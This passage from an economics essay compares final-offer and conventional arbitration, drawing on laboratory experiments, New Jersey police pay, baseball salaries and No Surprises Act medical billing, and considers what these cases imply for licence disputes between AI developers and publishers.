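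The match between the students' final offers and the theory may also be a coincidence, because their offers were about as far apart under combined arbitration, where in theory they should have met at 500. Deck and colleagues sent every pair to arbitration for 15 rounds before allowing any bargaining, so they also saw the offers of people who would normally have settled. Under ordinary final-offer rules, the offers neither converged nor matched the predicted equilibrium, in which both sides ask for everything. In the later rounds, pairs had a minute to bargain, and arbitration cost each side $15 out of $100 in experimental money. Under the ordinary rules 75% of pairs settled, compared with 93% under the amended rules, in which the loser's offer sets the price. The theory is better at predicting the direction in which offers move. In *Final Offer Arbitration With Asymmetric Evidence*, Kim,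 Promi and colleagues found that people generally adjust their offers as predicted when one side's case gets stronger.

A third possibility is that final-offer arbitration is harder to think about. To work out what a conventional award is worth, a bargainer needs to know only the average award. Under final offers, the bargainer must also guess what both sides will file and how often each will win. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which one side knows more than the other.

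### When one side knows more

In the experiments above, both sides had the same information about the arbitrator, but companies in a dispute often don't. When the US government considered the merger of AT&T and Time Warner, one objection to using final-offer arbitration to set the price of Time Warner's Turner channels was that a distributor would have to file an offer without knowing what similar distributors paid, which Turner would know. A small publisher facing an AI developer that has signed dozens of licences would be in the distributor's position.

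Dorobiala and colleagues tested this with 204 students at the University of Alabama in 1,530 negotiations. In each, a claimant sought money from a payer. Two-thirds of claims were weak, and for these the arbitrator's preferred award was equally likely to be anything from $0.50 to $3.00. The rest were strong, with a range of $2.50 to $5.00. Only the claimant knew whether the claim was weak or strong. The payer made a single offer, and if the claimant refused it, they went to arbitration, which cost each of them 75 cents.

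Under conventional arbitration, a claimant with a weak claim can expect an award of $1.75, or $1.00 after costs, and one with a strong claim can expect $3.00 after costs. The payer does best by offering $1.00, which claimants with weak claims accept and those with strong claims refuse. A third of negotiations should therefore end in arbitration.

Suppose the procedure uses final offers, which are filed only after talks have failed. A payer whose $1.00 has just been refused will conclude the claim is strong and file $2.50, the lowest award a strong claim could deserve. This gives a claimant with a weak claim a reason to refuse too. That claimant could file $3.00 against the payer's $2.50, and the arbitrator, who learns at the hearing that the claim is weak, would pick the $2.50 nine times out of ten. The average award would be $2.55, or $1.80 after costs. A conventional arbitrator would have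 corrected the payer's mistake, but a final-offer arbitrator has to choose between two figures that are both too high. So the payer must now offer $1.80 to settle a weak claim, and economists call the extra 80 cents, which the claimant gains from knowing more than the payer, an informational rent.

In theory this makes the payer worse off but leaves the dispute rate at a third. The students behaved differently:

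| Procedure | Disputes predicted | Disputes observed | Observed, weak claims | Observed, strong claims | Payer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 33% | 41% | 23% | 86% | $2.98 |
| Final offers filed after talks | 33% | 56% | 38% | 88% | $3.18 |
| Final offers filed before talks | 25% | 37% | 29% | 54% | $2.85 |

When final offers were filed after the talks, many payers did not see that they had to offer more. More than a quarter of their offers were between $1.00 and $1.79, enough to settle a weak claim under conventional arbitration but not under these rules, and claimants with weak claims refused 68% of them. Claimants seem to have had some sense that they should get more, but payers seem to have been much less aware of this. The extra disputes therefore look like the result of an arithmetic mistake that the rules made easy to make. A company with economists on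 its staff might avoid that mistake, but it would also have to estimate the odds, which the experimenters told the students.

The evidence that the better-informed side gained is weaker. Payers' average cost was 7% higher than under conventional arbitration, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Claimants with weak claims, who should have collected the 80 cents, made slightly less than under conventional arbitration.

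### What changes when the offers come first

The bottom row of the table uses the same final-offer rules in a different order. Both sides file binding offers and see each other's before the payer proposes a settlement, so the claimant has to commit to a figure before the talks. A claimant with a weak claim can bluff by filing $5.00, as a strong claimant would, but a bluffer who goes to a hearing can expect about $0.42 after costs, against $1.09 for a weak claimant who filed an honest $3.00. Some weak claimants therefore file honestly, and the payer can tell that their claims are weak and settle them cheaply. A $5.00 filing becomes better evidence of a strong claim, so the payer is more willing to respond with a high offer.

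The payer also files before any refusal, so it has no reason yet to assume the claimant is strong. Its best filing is a compromise of about $1.20 to $1.50, which gives weak claimants a much smaller rent than $2.50 does.

In the laboratory, the dispute rate was 19 points lower when offers came before the talks than when they came after. Most of this drop came from strong claims, of which 54% went to arbitration with early offers and 88% with late ones. The dispute rate with early offers was also 4 points lower than under conventional arbitration, but a difference that small could be chance. *Bargaining and information* (Pecorino and Van Boening, 2001) had already found fewer disputes when talks followed the filing of offers, in a much smaller experiment that did not test conventional arbitration.

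The result was weaker when the better-informed side proposed the settlement. In *Dispute Resolution in the Signaling Model* (Pecorino, Solomon and Van Boening, 2025), the claimant made a demand and the payer accepted or refused it. Conventional arbitration had the lowest dispute rate. The rate was 10 points higher when final offers were filed after the talks, and Dorobiala and colleagues report that it was 6 points higher when they were filed before the talks. Pecorino and colleagues attribute part of conventional arbitration's advantage to its simplicity, since fewer disputes under it came from demands that made no sense in theory. Across the two experiments, filing final offers before the talks led to slightly fewer disputes than conventional arbitration once and slightly more once, while filing them after the talks led to clearly more both times.

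Most earlier laboratory comparisons had the parties exchange offers late, which is not how final-offer arbitration usually works under standard rules. By default, the American Arbitration Association has the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing, though they can agree to do so as late as its opening. The poor laboratory results for final-offer arbitration therefore come mostly from experiments that left the parties no time to settle after exchanging offers.

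### Does arbitration become a habit?

A laboratory experiment can also separate the dependency effect from quarrelsomeness, because the same game can be run with and without an arbitrator. Bolton and Katok had 50 pairs of Pennsylvania State University students divide 100 chips, worth 24 cents each, 12 times with the same partner. For half of the pairs, a dispute meant that both students got nothing. For the other half, a conventional arbitrator gave each side about 45 chips on average and never more than 50, so neither side could do better in arbitration than by agreeing to an even split.

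The dispute rate fell from 18% in the first six rounds to 7% in the last six without an arbitrator, and from 37% to 22% with one. Pairs who had a dispute became less likely to have another, which contradicts the simplest version of the dependency effect. But they learned more slowly when an arbitrator was available, and Bolton and Katok propose that this slower learning is the real dependency effect. If they are right, a falling dispute rate under an arbitration law does not show that the law is harmless, because the rate might have fallen faster without it.

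Other experiments have had conflicting results. Currie and Farber (1992), in *Is Arbitration Addictive?*, found no evidence in laboratory data that using arbitration led to more of it, and only weak evidence among teachers in British Columbia. Dickinson, McEvoy and Bruner (2021), in *The impact of sleep restriction on interpersonal conflict resolution*, found that pairs who had used final-offer arbitration more in earlier rounds were less likely to settle later. The experimenters had told some participants to spend only five or six hours a night trying to sleep for the week beforehand, and the effect was stronger in sleepier pairs. If the dependency effect exists, it is probably small enough for details of the experimental design to hide it.

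### From students to companies

The most serious objection to this evidence is that a computer drew the awards at random. Final offers were meant to stop people from exaggerating to influence the arbitrator. Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, argues that the experiments cannot test for this, because nobody can influence a random draw by exaggerating. When Kritikos used human arbitrators instead, the ranking reversed. Disputes ended about 10% of negotiations without arbitration, a third under conventional arbitration, and slightly more than 10% under final offers. Equal splits also doubled, to 80% of negotiations under final offers.

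This is only one experiment, and it involved dividing about €13. An even split was the obvious fair answer to the arbitrator as well as the bargainers, so the bargainers could predict the award almost perfectly, which a publisher and an AI developer could not. Even so, the result limits what we can conclude from the computerised experiments. They show that final offers do not reduce disputes merely by making arbitration riskier, but not whether final offers help when the arbitrator would otherwise split the difference.

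Experiments with students playing for a few dollars can show whether a rule is confusing, and whether changing only the order of events changes behaviour, but they are poor predictors of how often companies will end up in disputes. Companies have lawyers and weeks to negotiate, and they may refuse a reasonable deal because it would set a price for later deals. Arbitration was also expensive relative to the claims in the Alabama experiment, where the two sides' costs totalled $1.50 on an average claim of about $2.40. In a $10m licence dispute, the costs might be a tenth of the fee or less. Ashenfelter and colleagues found that disputes become more common as they become cheaper, so companies could go to arbitration more readily than the students did.

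The comparison between arbitration and no arbitration applies least well to AI disputes. In the laboratory, when there is no arbitration, both sides lose the money if they fail to agree. A developer that fails to agree with a publisher may lose almost nothing, so arbitration can hardly reduce its losses from disagreement.

### Exchanging offers early

Lawmakers could most directly use the evidence on the order of events. In an AI licence dispute, the developer is usually the better-informed side because it has the usage logs, so the Alabama reasoning applies with the roles reversed. If the publisher files its offer only after the developer has refused to pay a high fee, it will tend to read the refusal as a sign of light use and ask for too little. A developer that uses the archive heavily can therefore profit by refusing. A law that copied the better version of the experiment would require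 both sides to file binding offers early and show them to each other, then leave some weeks for talks before the hearing. The offers would bind only if the case reached the arbitrator, so the parties could still settle on any figure.

Early offers may have other benefits. Dorobiala and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which the informed side was more likely to disclose what it knew after filing than before. The University of Arkansas' *Arbitration Disputants Should Share Bids before Decisions on How Much to Invest* reports that economists there concluded the parties should see each other's offers before deciding how much to spend on their cases. But early filing helps the publisher less if it has not yet seen the developer's logs. Lawmakers who choose final offers and let the parties file on the morning of the hearing would adopt the version that left more than half of the Alabama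 negotiations unsettled.

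## Police pay in New Jersey and baseball salaries

New Jersey offers the closest thing to a natural experiment on how towns and unions behave over years of bargaining with help from lawyers, which experiments with students cannot show. From 1978 to 1995, the state sent pay disputes involving police officers and firefighters to final-offer arbitration unless both sides preferred conventional arbitration. In 1996, it made conventional arbitration the default.

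### How the law worked

New Jersey gave its public employees the right to bargain collectively in 1968 but did not let them strike, and talks often ran on long after towns had set their budgets. A 1977 law required police and fire unions and their employers to start bargaining 120 days before a contract expired, and to go to arbitration if they had no deal with 60 days left. Unless both sides chose conventional arbitration, the arbitrator picked one side's final offer, treating all the economic issues as a package.

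A state agency sent both sides the same list of seven arbitrators. Each side struck out three names and ranked the other four, and the agency appointed the arbitrator with the best combined ranking. An arbitrator known to favour unions would soon have stopped getting appointments. The law listed criteria for the award, including the pay of comparable workers, the cost of living, the effect on taxpayers and the interests of the public. Arbitrators treat the interests of the public as the most important.

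### Why the unions kept winning

In the first three years some employers and unions chose conventional arbitration, so the same panel of arbitrators decided cases under both forms. *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter and Bloom, 1983) collected the results for the police. Offers and awards here are average percentage pay rises.

| | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' final offer | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
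| Unions' final offer | 7.1 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Share of final-offer cases won by unions | 68% | 65% | 73% |
| Average final-offer award | 6.6 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Average conventional award | 6.6 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Share of negotiations going to arbitration | 49% | 34% | 30% |

The conventional awards suggest that arbitrator bias does not explain the unions' record. In 1980 arbitrators who were free to choose any raise awarded 8.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The midpoint between the average final offers was 7.1%, so about 30% of arbitrators' preferred awards should have fallen below it, giving employers the win. Employers actually won 27% of cases. The unions' final offers averaged slightly more than the conventional awards, while the employers' averaged 2.6 points less.

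The same calculation gives 30% for 1979, when employers won 35%, and 42% for 1978, when they won only 32%. The 1978 fit is poor, and unions that asked for more that year were, oddly, more likely to win, which Ashenfelter and Bloom attributed to confusion about a new law. In the other two years they found no sign that arbitrators treated the two sides' offers differently. The comparison is weakened because only 99 cases went to conventional arbitration in the three years, all by agreement between the two sides, and pairs that can agree on a procedure may differ from pairs that can't.

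Unions still won 63% of the 586 final-offer cases from 1978 to 1995 that Kong and colleagues analysed. The study attributes this to the unions' caution. In a simulation of the same cases, unions that don't mind risk asked for raises of 8.7% instead of 8.1% and won only half the time. The cautious unions got a slightly higher average award (7.6% against 7.4%), partly because employers facing a moderate demand also moderated their offers. But a cautious union would have accepted a guaranteed 6.6% to avoid the hearing, so a union can have a high win rate and still be in a weak bargaining position.

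Ashenfelter and Dahl (2012), in *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*, think the main reason was that unions learned sooner than employers to hire an expert, usually a lawyer. They read the written records of 896 final-offer cases. The employer's share of wins depended heavily on who had help:

| | Union without an expert | Union with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Employer without an expert | 41% | 19% |
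| Employer with an expert | 71% | 45% |

When both sides hired an expert, the result was statistically no different from when neither did, so the fees gained them nothing. But neither side could safely go without one. In the mid-1980s an expert cost a union about $5,000 and an employer up to $15,000. A permanent 1% rise was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, so a force of five to ten officers was enough to justify the fee. Employers learned this from losing cases. Among those that had faced a union's expert without one of their own, the losers were 26 percentage points more likely than the winners to hire one the next time. The share of cases with experts on both sides rose from 31% in 1978 to 82% at the end of the period, and the employers' win rate moved towards half. Ashenfelter and Dahl acknowledge that some of the experts' apparent effect may not be real, because a party may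 be more willing to pay for an expert when it has a strong case.

The two studies differ on how much risk aversion can explain. Ashenfelter and Dahl calculate that with a conventional allowance for risk aversion the employer would still win 49% of the time, because the sides are arguing over a small part of a salary. Kong and colleagues estimate that unions are far more risk averse. By their estimate, a union would give up about 0.28 of a percentage point of pay to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower pay by one point, compared with about 0.01 under the more conventional allowance. Their estimate of the unions' risk aversion falls by nearly half if they use only cases with experts on both sides, so some of what they measure as risk aversion is probably employers' inexperience. Some of it may be politics, since a union leader has to explain a lost case to the members, and neither explanation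 requires a biased arbitrator.

Win rates can also mislead because they cover only the disputes that did not settle. If employers gave way whenever a union's case was strong, mostly weak union cases would reach a hearing, and a 50% win rate would not reflect the unions' success in settlements. Kong and colleagues looked for this problem and found that, in their model, the strength of the union's case does not affect the chance of a settlement. This is somewhat reassuring if the model is right.

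### How arbitrators weigh the facts against the offers

The chilling effect depends on arbitrators giving weight to the offers. It is hard to tell from real cases whether they do, because the offers depend on the facts. A union in a rich town asks for more, and the arbitrator may also award more because the town is rich. Farber and Bazerman avoided this problem by using invented cases.

They mailed 25 imaginary pay disputes to 584 American arbitrators, and 64 sent back usable answers, giving 1,522 decisions. Each case listed the present wage, local and national pay for similar work, inflation, pay rises in comparable contracts, the company's financial health and both sides' offers. The offers varied independently of the facts, so some were absurd for their case. Each arbitrator wrote down the award they would make if free to set any amount, and then which offer they would choose if they had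 to pick one.

One case concerned a broadcasting company in fair financial health, with inflation at 11% and comparable rises of about 8%. Management offered 1.4% and the union wanted 13.2%. By Farber and Bazerman's estimates, the facts justified a rise of about 8.5%. The union's figure was closer to this than management's, so roughly five arbitrators in six would have chosen it under final-offer rules, even though it was almost five points above that estimate.

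Across all the cases, the weight arbitrators put on the facts was 0.75 plus 1.69 times the gap between the offers, written as a decimal. The facts got about 78% of the weight when the offers were two percentage points apart and about 92% when they were ten points apart. Comparable contracts mattered most. An extra point in those contracts raised the award by about 0.4 points, and an extra point of inflation raised it by 0.2. A company in poor shape paid about two points less than one in fair shape.

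This leaves little reward for exaggeration. At the average gap, a union that raised its demand by one point would have added about 0.04 points to a conventional award. An employer that cut its offer by one point would have lowered the award by about 0.09 points, because the arbitrators gave management's offer twice the weight of the union's. Bargainers may still hold back concessions because they believe that arbitrators split the difference.

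The arbitrators disagreed a good deal. The standard deviation of their awards in the same case averaged about 1.75 points, not far below the roughly two points in New Jersey's conventional awards, and they all chose the same final offer in only two of the 25 cases. However, they judged by nearly the same standard under both forms of arbitration. The rises that the facts seemed to justify differed by only about 0.1 points on average between the awards they set freely and their choices between final offers. Each arbitrator chose an offer just after writing down an award, which pushes towards that result, and only about one in nine of those approached took part. But New Jersey's early records, which come from real cases, point the same way.

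### What changed in 1996

New Jersey switched to conventional arbitration because final offers were thought to have raised police and fire pay. Kong and colleagues tested this on the 119 cases that conventional arbitrators decided from 1996 to 2000, using a model fitted to earlier cases to simulate the awards under final offers. The simulated awards averaged 3.75%, against the 3.70% that the arbitrators actually gave. Kong, Silveira and Tang's *Online Appendix* directly compares 158 cases from before and after the switch and finds conventional awards 0.8 percentage points lower, but the researchers think this figure may be exaggerated because the two groups of cases differed in other ways. Final offers probably did raise pay, but by less than people believed.

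The offers changed much more. They were 2.5 points apart on average under conventional arbitration, and would have been 0.9 points apart under final offers. Stevens expected this, but the wider gap did not lead to more arbitration. The number of awards per year hardly changed after the switch, and Kong and colleagues calculate that the prospect of a hearing was worth the same to a union under either form, to within 0.1 points of pay.

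One likely reason the offers could move so far apart without affecting settlements is that parties file offers to argue their case at a hearing, and a party can file a high one after being quite flexible in private. New Jersey arbitrators say they disregard positions the parties took before their final offers, so a concession in earlier talks doesn't weaken a party's case if the talks fail.

In *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, Bazerman and Farber (1987) treated it as well known that settlements were much more common under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration, citing experiments and field studies. This puzzled them because their own calculations gave conventional arbitration the wider settlement range, and they concluded that optimism alone could not explain why bargaining fails. In New Jersey, there was no such difference in settlement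 rates. I would give New Jersey more weight than comparisons between states because the towns, unions and type of dispute stayed largely the same, although the state also began choosing arbitrators at random in 1996.

Kong and colleagues estimate that awards differed from the pay rise that would best have served the public by an average of 0.19 points under conventional arbitration and 0.35 points under final-offer arbitration. These estimates come from the model because nobody can observe that ideal rise. The evidence that awards affect how people work is more direct. Ashenfelter and Dahl cite a study by the economist Alexandre Mas, who found that policing got worse in the months after New Jersey officers lost a case, and that the decline was larger the further the award fell below what the union had asked for.

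### Did arbitration become a habit?

The share of police negotiations that ended in arbitration fell from 49% in the law's first year to 30% two years later. Ashenfelter and Bloom interpret the decline as the parties learning what arbitrators would award. They expected the rate to level off at 25% or more.

Later records show that 319 municipalities went to final-offer arbitration at least once between 1978 and 1995. About 41% of them did so only once and 12% did so five times or more, in a period when most would have negotiated six to nine contracts with each union. Most towns that tried arbitration did not use it regularly. A minority may have, though some of those towns may have had several unions to deal with.

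### Why baseball settles

Baseball's best-known arbitration system covers players with roughly three to six years in the major leagues, who are not yet free to sign with other clubs. The players' union insisted on it in collective bargaining, and the first hearings took place in 1974. In January the player and the club exchange salary figures for the coming season. If they don't settle, a panel of three arbitrators hears the case some weeks later and must choose one of the two figures.

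Well over a hundred players are eligible in a normal year, and very few reach a hearing. None did in 2013, and 22 did in 2018, an unusually high number. The two sides' figures can be close even when they fail to settle. In 2024 Vladimir Guerrero Jr. asked the Toronto Blue Jays for $19.9m, the club offered $18.05m, and the panel chose the player's figure. If that gap followed the formula from the licence dispute, the two sides' uncertainty about the panel's preferred award was only about $0.7m, or 4% of the salary, compared with the 20% assumed in the licence example.

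Players and clubs can predict the panel well because both sides have the same statistics on every player and know what similar players earn. The collective agreement also lists the admissible evidence, including the player's last season, career record and the salaries of comparable players, and excludes the club's finances and any earlier offers. A player's agent and a club official can therefore work out much the same range before they start talking.

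The fixed timetable also helps produce settlements, which come in bursts. Many players settle on or just before the day for exchanging figures. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021) measured the daily probability that an open case would settle. That probability dipped at around ten days to two weeks, even excluding 2017 and 2018, which had abnormally many hearings.

Repeated dealing has mixed effects. Agents and clubs meet every winter, so a party that bluffs will be at a disadvantage in later negotiations. But each salary also becomes a benchmark for the next player's, which gives a club a reason to fight over a small sum. Many clubs refuse to negotiate a one-year deal after the two sides exchange figures, even though they have weeks to talk before the hearing, as in the better version of the Alabama experiment. This makes the exchange date the effective deadline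 for those deals.

Each autumn, the club can also avoid arbitration by not offering a player a contract, which leaves the player free to sign elsewhere. This limits what a player can gain from the threat of a hearing, though a good player will have other bidders.

None of this proves that arbitration helps players. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* argues that it more often than not hurts players without solid evidence. If the caution argument were right, a lone player would file the safer figure and win more often, but clubs have won somewhat more than half of all hearings. Perhaps agents with dozens of clients are not especially cautious. Win rates are no better a guide to fairness here than in New Jersey.

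### Which of these conditions AI disputes would share

A dispute over a content licence would lack the public statistics and known prices that baseball has. A law could order disclosure, and it could make awards easier to predict by listing the facts arbitrators should consider, as baseball's collective agreement does. It could also set a calendar for the arbitration at no cost.

The early years of arbitration between publishers and AI developers would probably look like New Jersey in 1978, when half of all negotiations went to arbitration because nobody knew what an award would be. A large developer would have the most reason to fight the first cases, since it will face many publishers and each award would be used as a comparison in later cases. It would also have experienced lawyers from the start. A small publisher without them would be in the position of the New Jersey employers who won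 19% of the time. This is a strong argument for letting publishers bargain and litigate together.

Auditors and developers are few and would deal with each other repeatedly, as agents and clubs do. But access to a model has no published prices or performance statistics like those in baseball, so an arbitrator would have little to compare it with. After an incident, the victim and the developer may never meet again, but an arbitrator could compare the claim with court awards for similar losses, at least for ordinary kinds of damage.

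The biggest difference from baseball is what happens if the two sides stop dealing with each other. A player released by one club can look for another, but a publisher dropped by an AI developer may find few other buyers. An arbitration award also doesn't control how the losing side behaves afterwards. Police officers in New Jersey did their jobs less well after losing in arbitration, and a developer that had to pay a publisher more than it wanted could show the publisher's articles less often.

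## American medical bills: final-offer arbitration at scale

The United States has used final-offer arbitration for medical bills since 2022, under the No Surprises Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. Doctors and hospitals filed about 2.6 million disputes in 2025, while baseball panels hear a couple of dozen cases in a busy year. An insurer's network is the set of doctors and hospitals that have agreed prices with it. Before the Act, patients could choose a hospital in their network and still be treated by an emergency doctor or radiologist from outside it, who could bill them for whatever the insurer did not pay. About 20% of hospital admissions that began in an emergency department led to such a surprise bill, according to *Arbitration and Negotiated Prices* (Chartock and Whaley, 2025). Now the patient owes no more than for similar care inside the network, and the insurer and the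 doctor must settle the rest.

Congress considered fixing the price by formula and chose arbitration instead. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group, reports that doctors' companies backed by private equity had spent at least $57m by April 2020 on advertisements in favour of arbitration.

### One bill, step by step

Suppose an insurer's benchmark for an emergency visit is $200. The insurer calculates this benchmark, which the Act calls the qualifying payment amount, as the median rate in its own contracts for the same service, specialty and region in January 2019, adjusted for inflation. Initial payments in late 2025 were typically about 90% of the benchmark, so the doctor in this example has received $180, including the patient's share.

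If the doctor wants more, the two sides must first negotiate for 30 business days. If they do not agree, either can file for arbitration within the next four business days. Nearly all filers are doctors, hospitals or companies acting for them. The filer proposes an arbitrator from the private companies the government has certified. If the insurer objects and the two cannot agree on another, the government assigns one. Each side then submits one figure and cannot change it. The offers come after talks have failed, the order that left the most disputes unsettled in the Alabama experiment.

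The arbitrator must consider the benchmark, the doctor's training and experience, the hospital's teaching status, each side's market share and the rates in any earlier contract between them. The Act forbids considering what the doctor billed or what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, would pay. Brookings' *Assessing early experience with arbitration under the No Surprises Act* notes that arbitrators get no instructions on how to turn the required factors into a decision.

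Suppose the doctor asks for $630 and the insurer offers $200. The doctor should win if the arbitrator thinks the visit is worth more than $415, the midpoint. If the doctor wins, the insurer owes another $450 and pays the arbitration company's fee, which in 2026 is between $425 and $800 for a single bill. If the insurer wins, the doctor pays that fee. Each side also pays the government $15, win or lose.

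### The official figures

Federal agencies forecast about 22,000 disputes a year. Filings in 2025 were more than 100 times that number, and providers (doctors, hospitals and air ambulance companies) filed another 1.75 million in the first half of 2026, according to Hoadley and Watts (2026), in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs*. (IDR, for independent dispute resolution, is the Act's name for the arbitration.) The most detailed official data are in CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*, from the agency that runs the process:

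| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes filed | 1,186,812 | 1,372,563 |
| Disputes closed | 1,349,343 | 1,449,900 |
| Awards | 1,082,247 | 1,145,039 |
| Awards within the 30-business-day limit | 37% | 62% |
| Share of awards won by providers | 88% | 85% |
| Awards by default | 22% | 17% |
| Share of filings from the ten largest filers | 69% | 66% |

These disputes are a small share of the bills that the Act covers. In an insurers' survey, providers accepted about 76% of initial payments, settled another 18% of bills in negotiation and took 6% to arbitration. About a quarter of contested bills therefore went to arbitration, close to New Jersey's 30% in 1980. If the survey is right, there were many arbitrations because there were many bills, not because bargaining failed unusually often. But the survey covers 2024, and filings rose 77% the following year.

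An arbitrator must rule against a side that defaults by failing to submit an offer or pay its fees. Providers won 90% of these default awards in the second half of 2025, but they also won 84% of the other cases, so defaults do not explain their high win rate.

The winning offer was above the benchmark in 87% of cases. Hoadley and Watts calculate that the median winning offer in 2025 was 4.45 times the benchmark when providers won and 1.05 times when insurers won. Providers' median winning offer was 3.15 times the benchmark for emergency care, as in the $630 example, but 24.5 times for neurology and 32 times for breast implants and reconstruction. The top 10% of awards started at 12 times the benchmark in 2024 and nearly 18 times in 2025.

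A few companies file a large share of the disputes. HaloMD, which files on behalf of doctors and hospitals, and the staffing companies TeamHealth and SCP Health together filed 38% of disputes in the second half of 2025. When Hoadley and Watts counted individual bills instead of filings, Radiology Partners, HaloMD and TeamHealth accounted for more than three-quarters of the bills resolved in 2025. Radiology Partners had the most bills but was not among the top three filers, probably because it puts many bills into each filing. Filings are also concentrated in Texas, which had 524,630 in the second half of 2025. No other state reached 100,000, according to HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff.

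Arbitrators found 19% of disputes ineligible in the second half of 2025, down from 69% in the first months of the process. The usual reasons were that a state law covered the bill or that the filer had not waited the required 90 days after an award between the same parties on a similar service. The official share may be too low. ERIC (2026), a lobby group for large employers, cites an insurers' survey in which nearly 40% of disputes begun in 2024 should have been ineligible. The official figure for late 2024 was 20%. Neither figure is neutral, because insurers save money when an arbitrator throws out a dispute and arbitrators get paid only for disputes they accept.

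The backlog was mostly gone by the end of 2025, when 98% of all disputes ever filed were resolved or less than 30 business days old. The median time to an award fell from 96 days in the third quarter of 2024 to 25 days in the fourth quarter of 2025.

### Gaming or underpayment

Hoadley and Watts estimate that the process had cost $22.4bn by the end of 2025. About $15.6bn of this was the part of awards above the benchmark, and the rest was paperwork and fees. *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations* (Atta, 2026) reports an Employee Benefit Research Institute estimate that, for employers' health plans alone, arbitration added $8.39bn to what plans owed for disputes closed in 2025, or 63 cents per $100 of plan costs. Critics say a few large filers have learned to exploit the system. *Doctors Hated the No Surprises Act* (Tradeoffs, 2026), a podcast's summary of newspaper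 reporting, describes one doctor who received $440,000 from an insurer that paid an average of $10,000 for the same procedure. The doctors in that reporting said they were using arbitration to get fair prices from insurers.

The doctors' case depends on the benchmark being too low. Chartock and Whaley tested this using the prices that federal rules have required insurers to publish since 2022. For the emergency visit that appears most often in disputes, the benchmark was only slightly below the median published price, while the median award was higher than about 98.5% of published prices. The published lists may include prices for services that the doctor never provides, as the benchmarks did. But even if half of the listed prices were for such services, the median award would still exceed about 97% of the rest.

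Hoadley and Watts also recalculated their 2025 estimate assuming that the fair price was double the benchmark. The total fell by only about $2.3bn, from about $16.5bn. Rosso and Shen (2025), in *No Surprises Act Independent Dispute Resolution Process and Data Analysis for 2024*, found that the median winning offer in neurology rose from just over 3 times the benchmark in early 2023 to nearly 17 times in late 2024. Underpayment alone is hard to accept as the explanation for this rise, because the benchmark cannot have become five times less accurate in two years. New kinds of cases may account for part of the increase, but filers were probably also learning how much they could ask for and still win.

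Why would arbitrators accept such offers? Chartock and Whaley first fitted the standard model from the licence dispute. It implied that arbitrators' average preferred award was about 11 times the benchmark, which the researchers do not believe. They also doubt that caution explains the win rate, as it may have done for New Jersey's police unions, because large companies with private equity behind them have little reason to fear losing one case. Their preferred explanation is that arbitration companies earn a fee for every case and can attract more cases by being generous. If *x* is the fair price, the arbitrator's preferred award becomes

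*w* = *x* + (1 − *α*)*fk* / 2*α*

where *f* is the fee per case, *k* is the number of extra cases that each additional dollar of generosity brings in, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is how much the arbitrator cares about the fair price compared with revenue. An arbitrator with no interest in revenue (*α* = 1) prefers the fair price. Otherwise, doubling the fee doubles the excess.

Data naming the arbitration companies, which the government first released for late 2025, fit this explanation. Island Peer Review Organization ruled for providers in 99.4% of its cases in the last quarter, with a median award of six times the benchmark. Medical Evaluators of Texas ruled for providers in 54.5%, with a median of 1.59 times. Hoadley and Watts found that the most generous companies also got the most cases. The gap does not measure bias exactly, because the companies' caseloads may differ. A provider with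 an extreme claim has every reason to propose a generous arbitrator. CPR's *Feds Drop a Pair of No Surprises Arbitrators* reports that in November 2026 the government refused to recertify Island Peer Review Organization and one other of the 17 arbitration companies. Both said they could appeal, according to Pifer Parduhn's *CMS ousts 2 No Surprises arbiters as critics question impartiality* (2026).

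Insurers have also contributed to the lopsided results. Chartock and Whaley found that insurers often offered exactly the benchmark, or nothing. An offer of zero can make sense. If the arbitrator's preferred award is twice the benchmark and the provider asks for more than four times the benchmark, zero is closer to the preferred award. But the researchers think most insurers that offer zero are protesting against the system. An insurer may also fear that a higher offer on one bill would become evidence against it on thousands of others.

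Generous awards also affect bills that never reach an arbitrator. In *The No Surprises Act's Surprises* (2026), Barwick, Li and colleagues found that groups of doctors became less likely to stay in insurers' networks after their first win. They found weaker evidence that insurers more exposed to arbitration raised their premiums. By contrast, Cooper, Scott Morton and Shekita, in *Surprise! Out-of-Network Billing for Emergency Care in the United States* (2020), found that doctors in New York sent far fewer out-of-network bills after the state introduced its earlier binding arbitration scheme. That result encouraged hopes for a national scheme, and the Congressional Budget Office expected the federal Act to lower premiums by up to 1%. But Cooper and colleagues studied one state's emergency care, before companies had built businesses around filing disputes in bulk.

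### Who gets to set the benchmark

Doctors have sued the government over how much weight arbitrators should give the benchmark and how insurers should calculate it. The agencies' first rules told arbitrators to favour the offer closer to the benchmark, and a revised version told them to consider the benchmark before anything else. The Texas Medical Association challenged both and won. On appeal, in *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2024), the Fifth Circuit cited a Supreme Court case for the point that a starting figure influences the outcome.

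The full court ruled on the calculation in August 2026, in a case with the same name. Insurers often send doctors a standard price list covering every service, and doctors negotiate only the prices of services they expect to provide. The prices left unnegotiated, called "ghost rates", can be as low as $1. The agencies had told insurers to exclude rates of $0 and count every other contracted rate once, however many bills they had paid at that rate. Suppose an insurer's contracts list an emergency visit at three ghost rates of $60 and four other rates of $200, $220, $250 and $260. The median is $200 with the ghost rates and $235 without them.

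The Fifth Circuit held in *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026) that ghost rates do not count toward the benchmark, because the Act refers to services "provided by a provider". It also held that insurers must include bonus payments but can leave out one-off deals, which are common for air ambulances. The judges inferred from the large number of disputes, the providers' win rate and the share of awards above the benchmark that the old benchmarks were artificially low. These figures are weak evidence, since generous arbitrators would produce them too.

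The ruling may not change awards much either. If the insurer in the example raised its offer from $200 to $235, the midpoint between the offers would rise only from $415 to about $433, so the doctor's $630 would still usually win. The government can also let insurers keep using their old benchmarks until they calculate new ones, as it did during the appeal.

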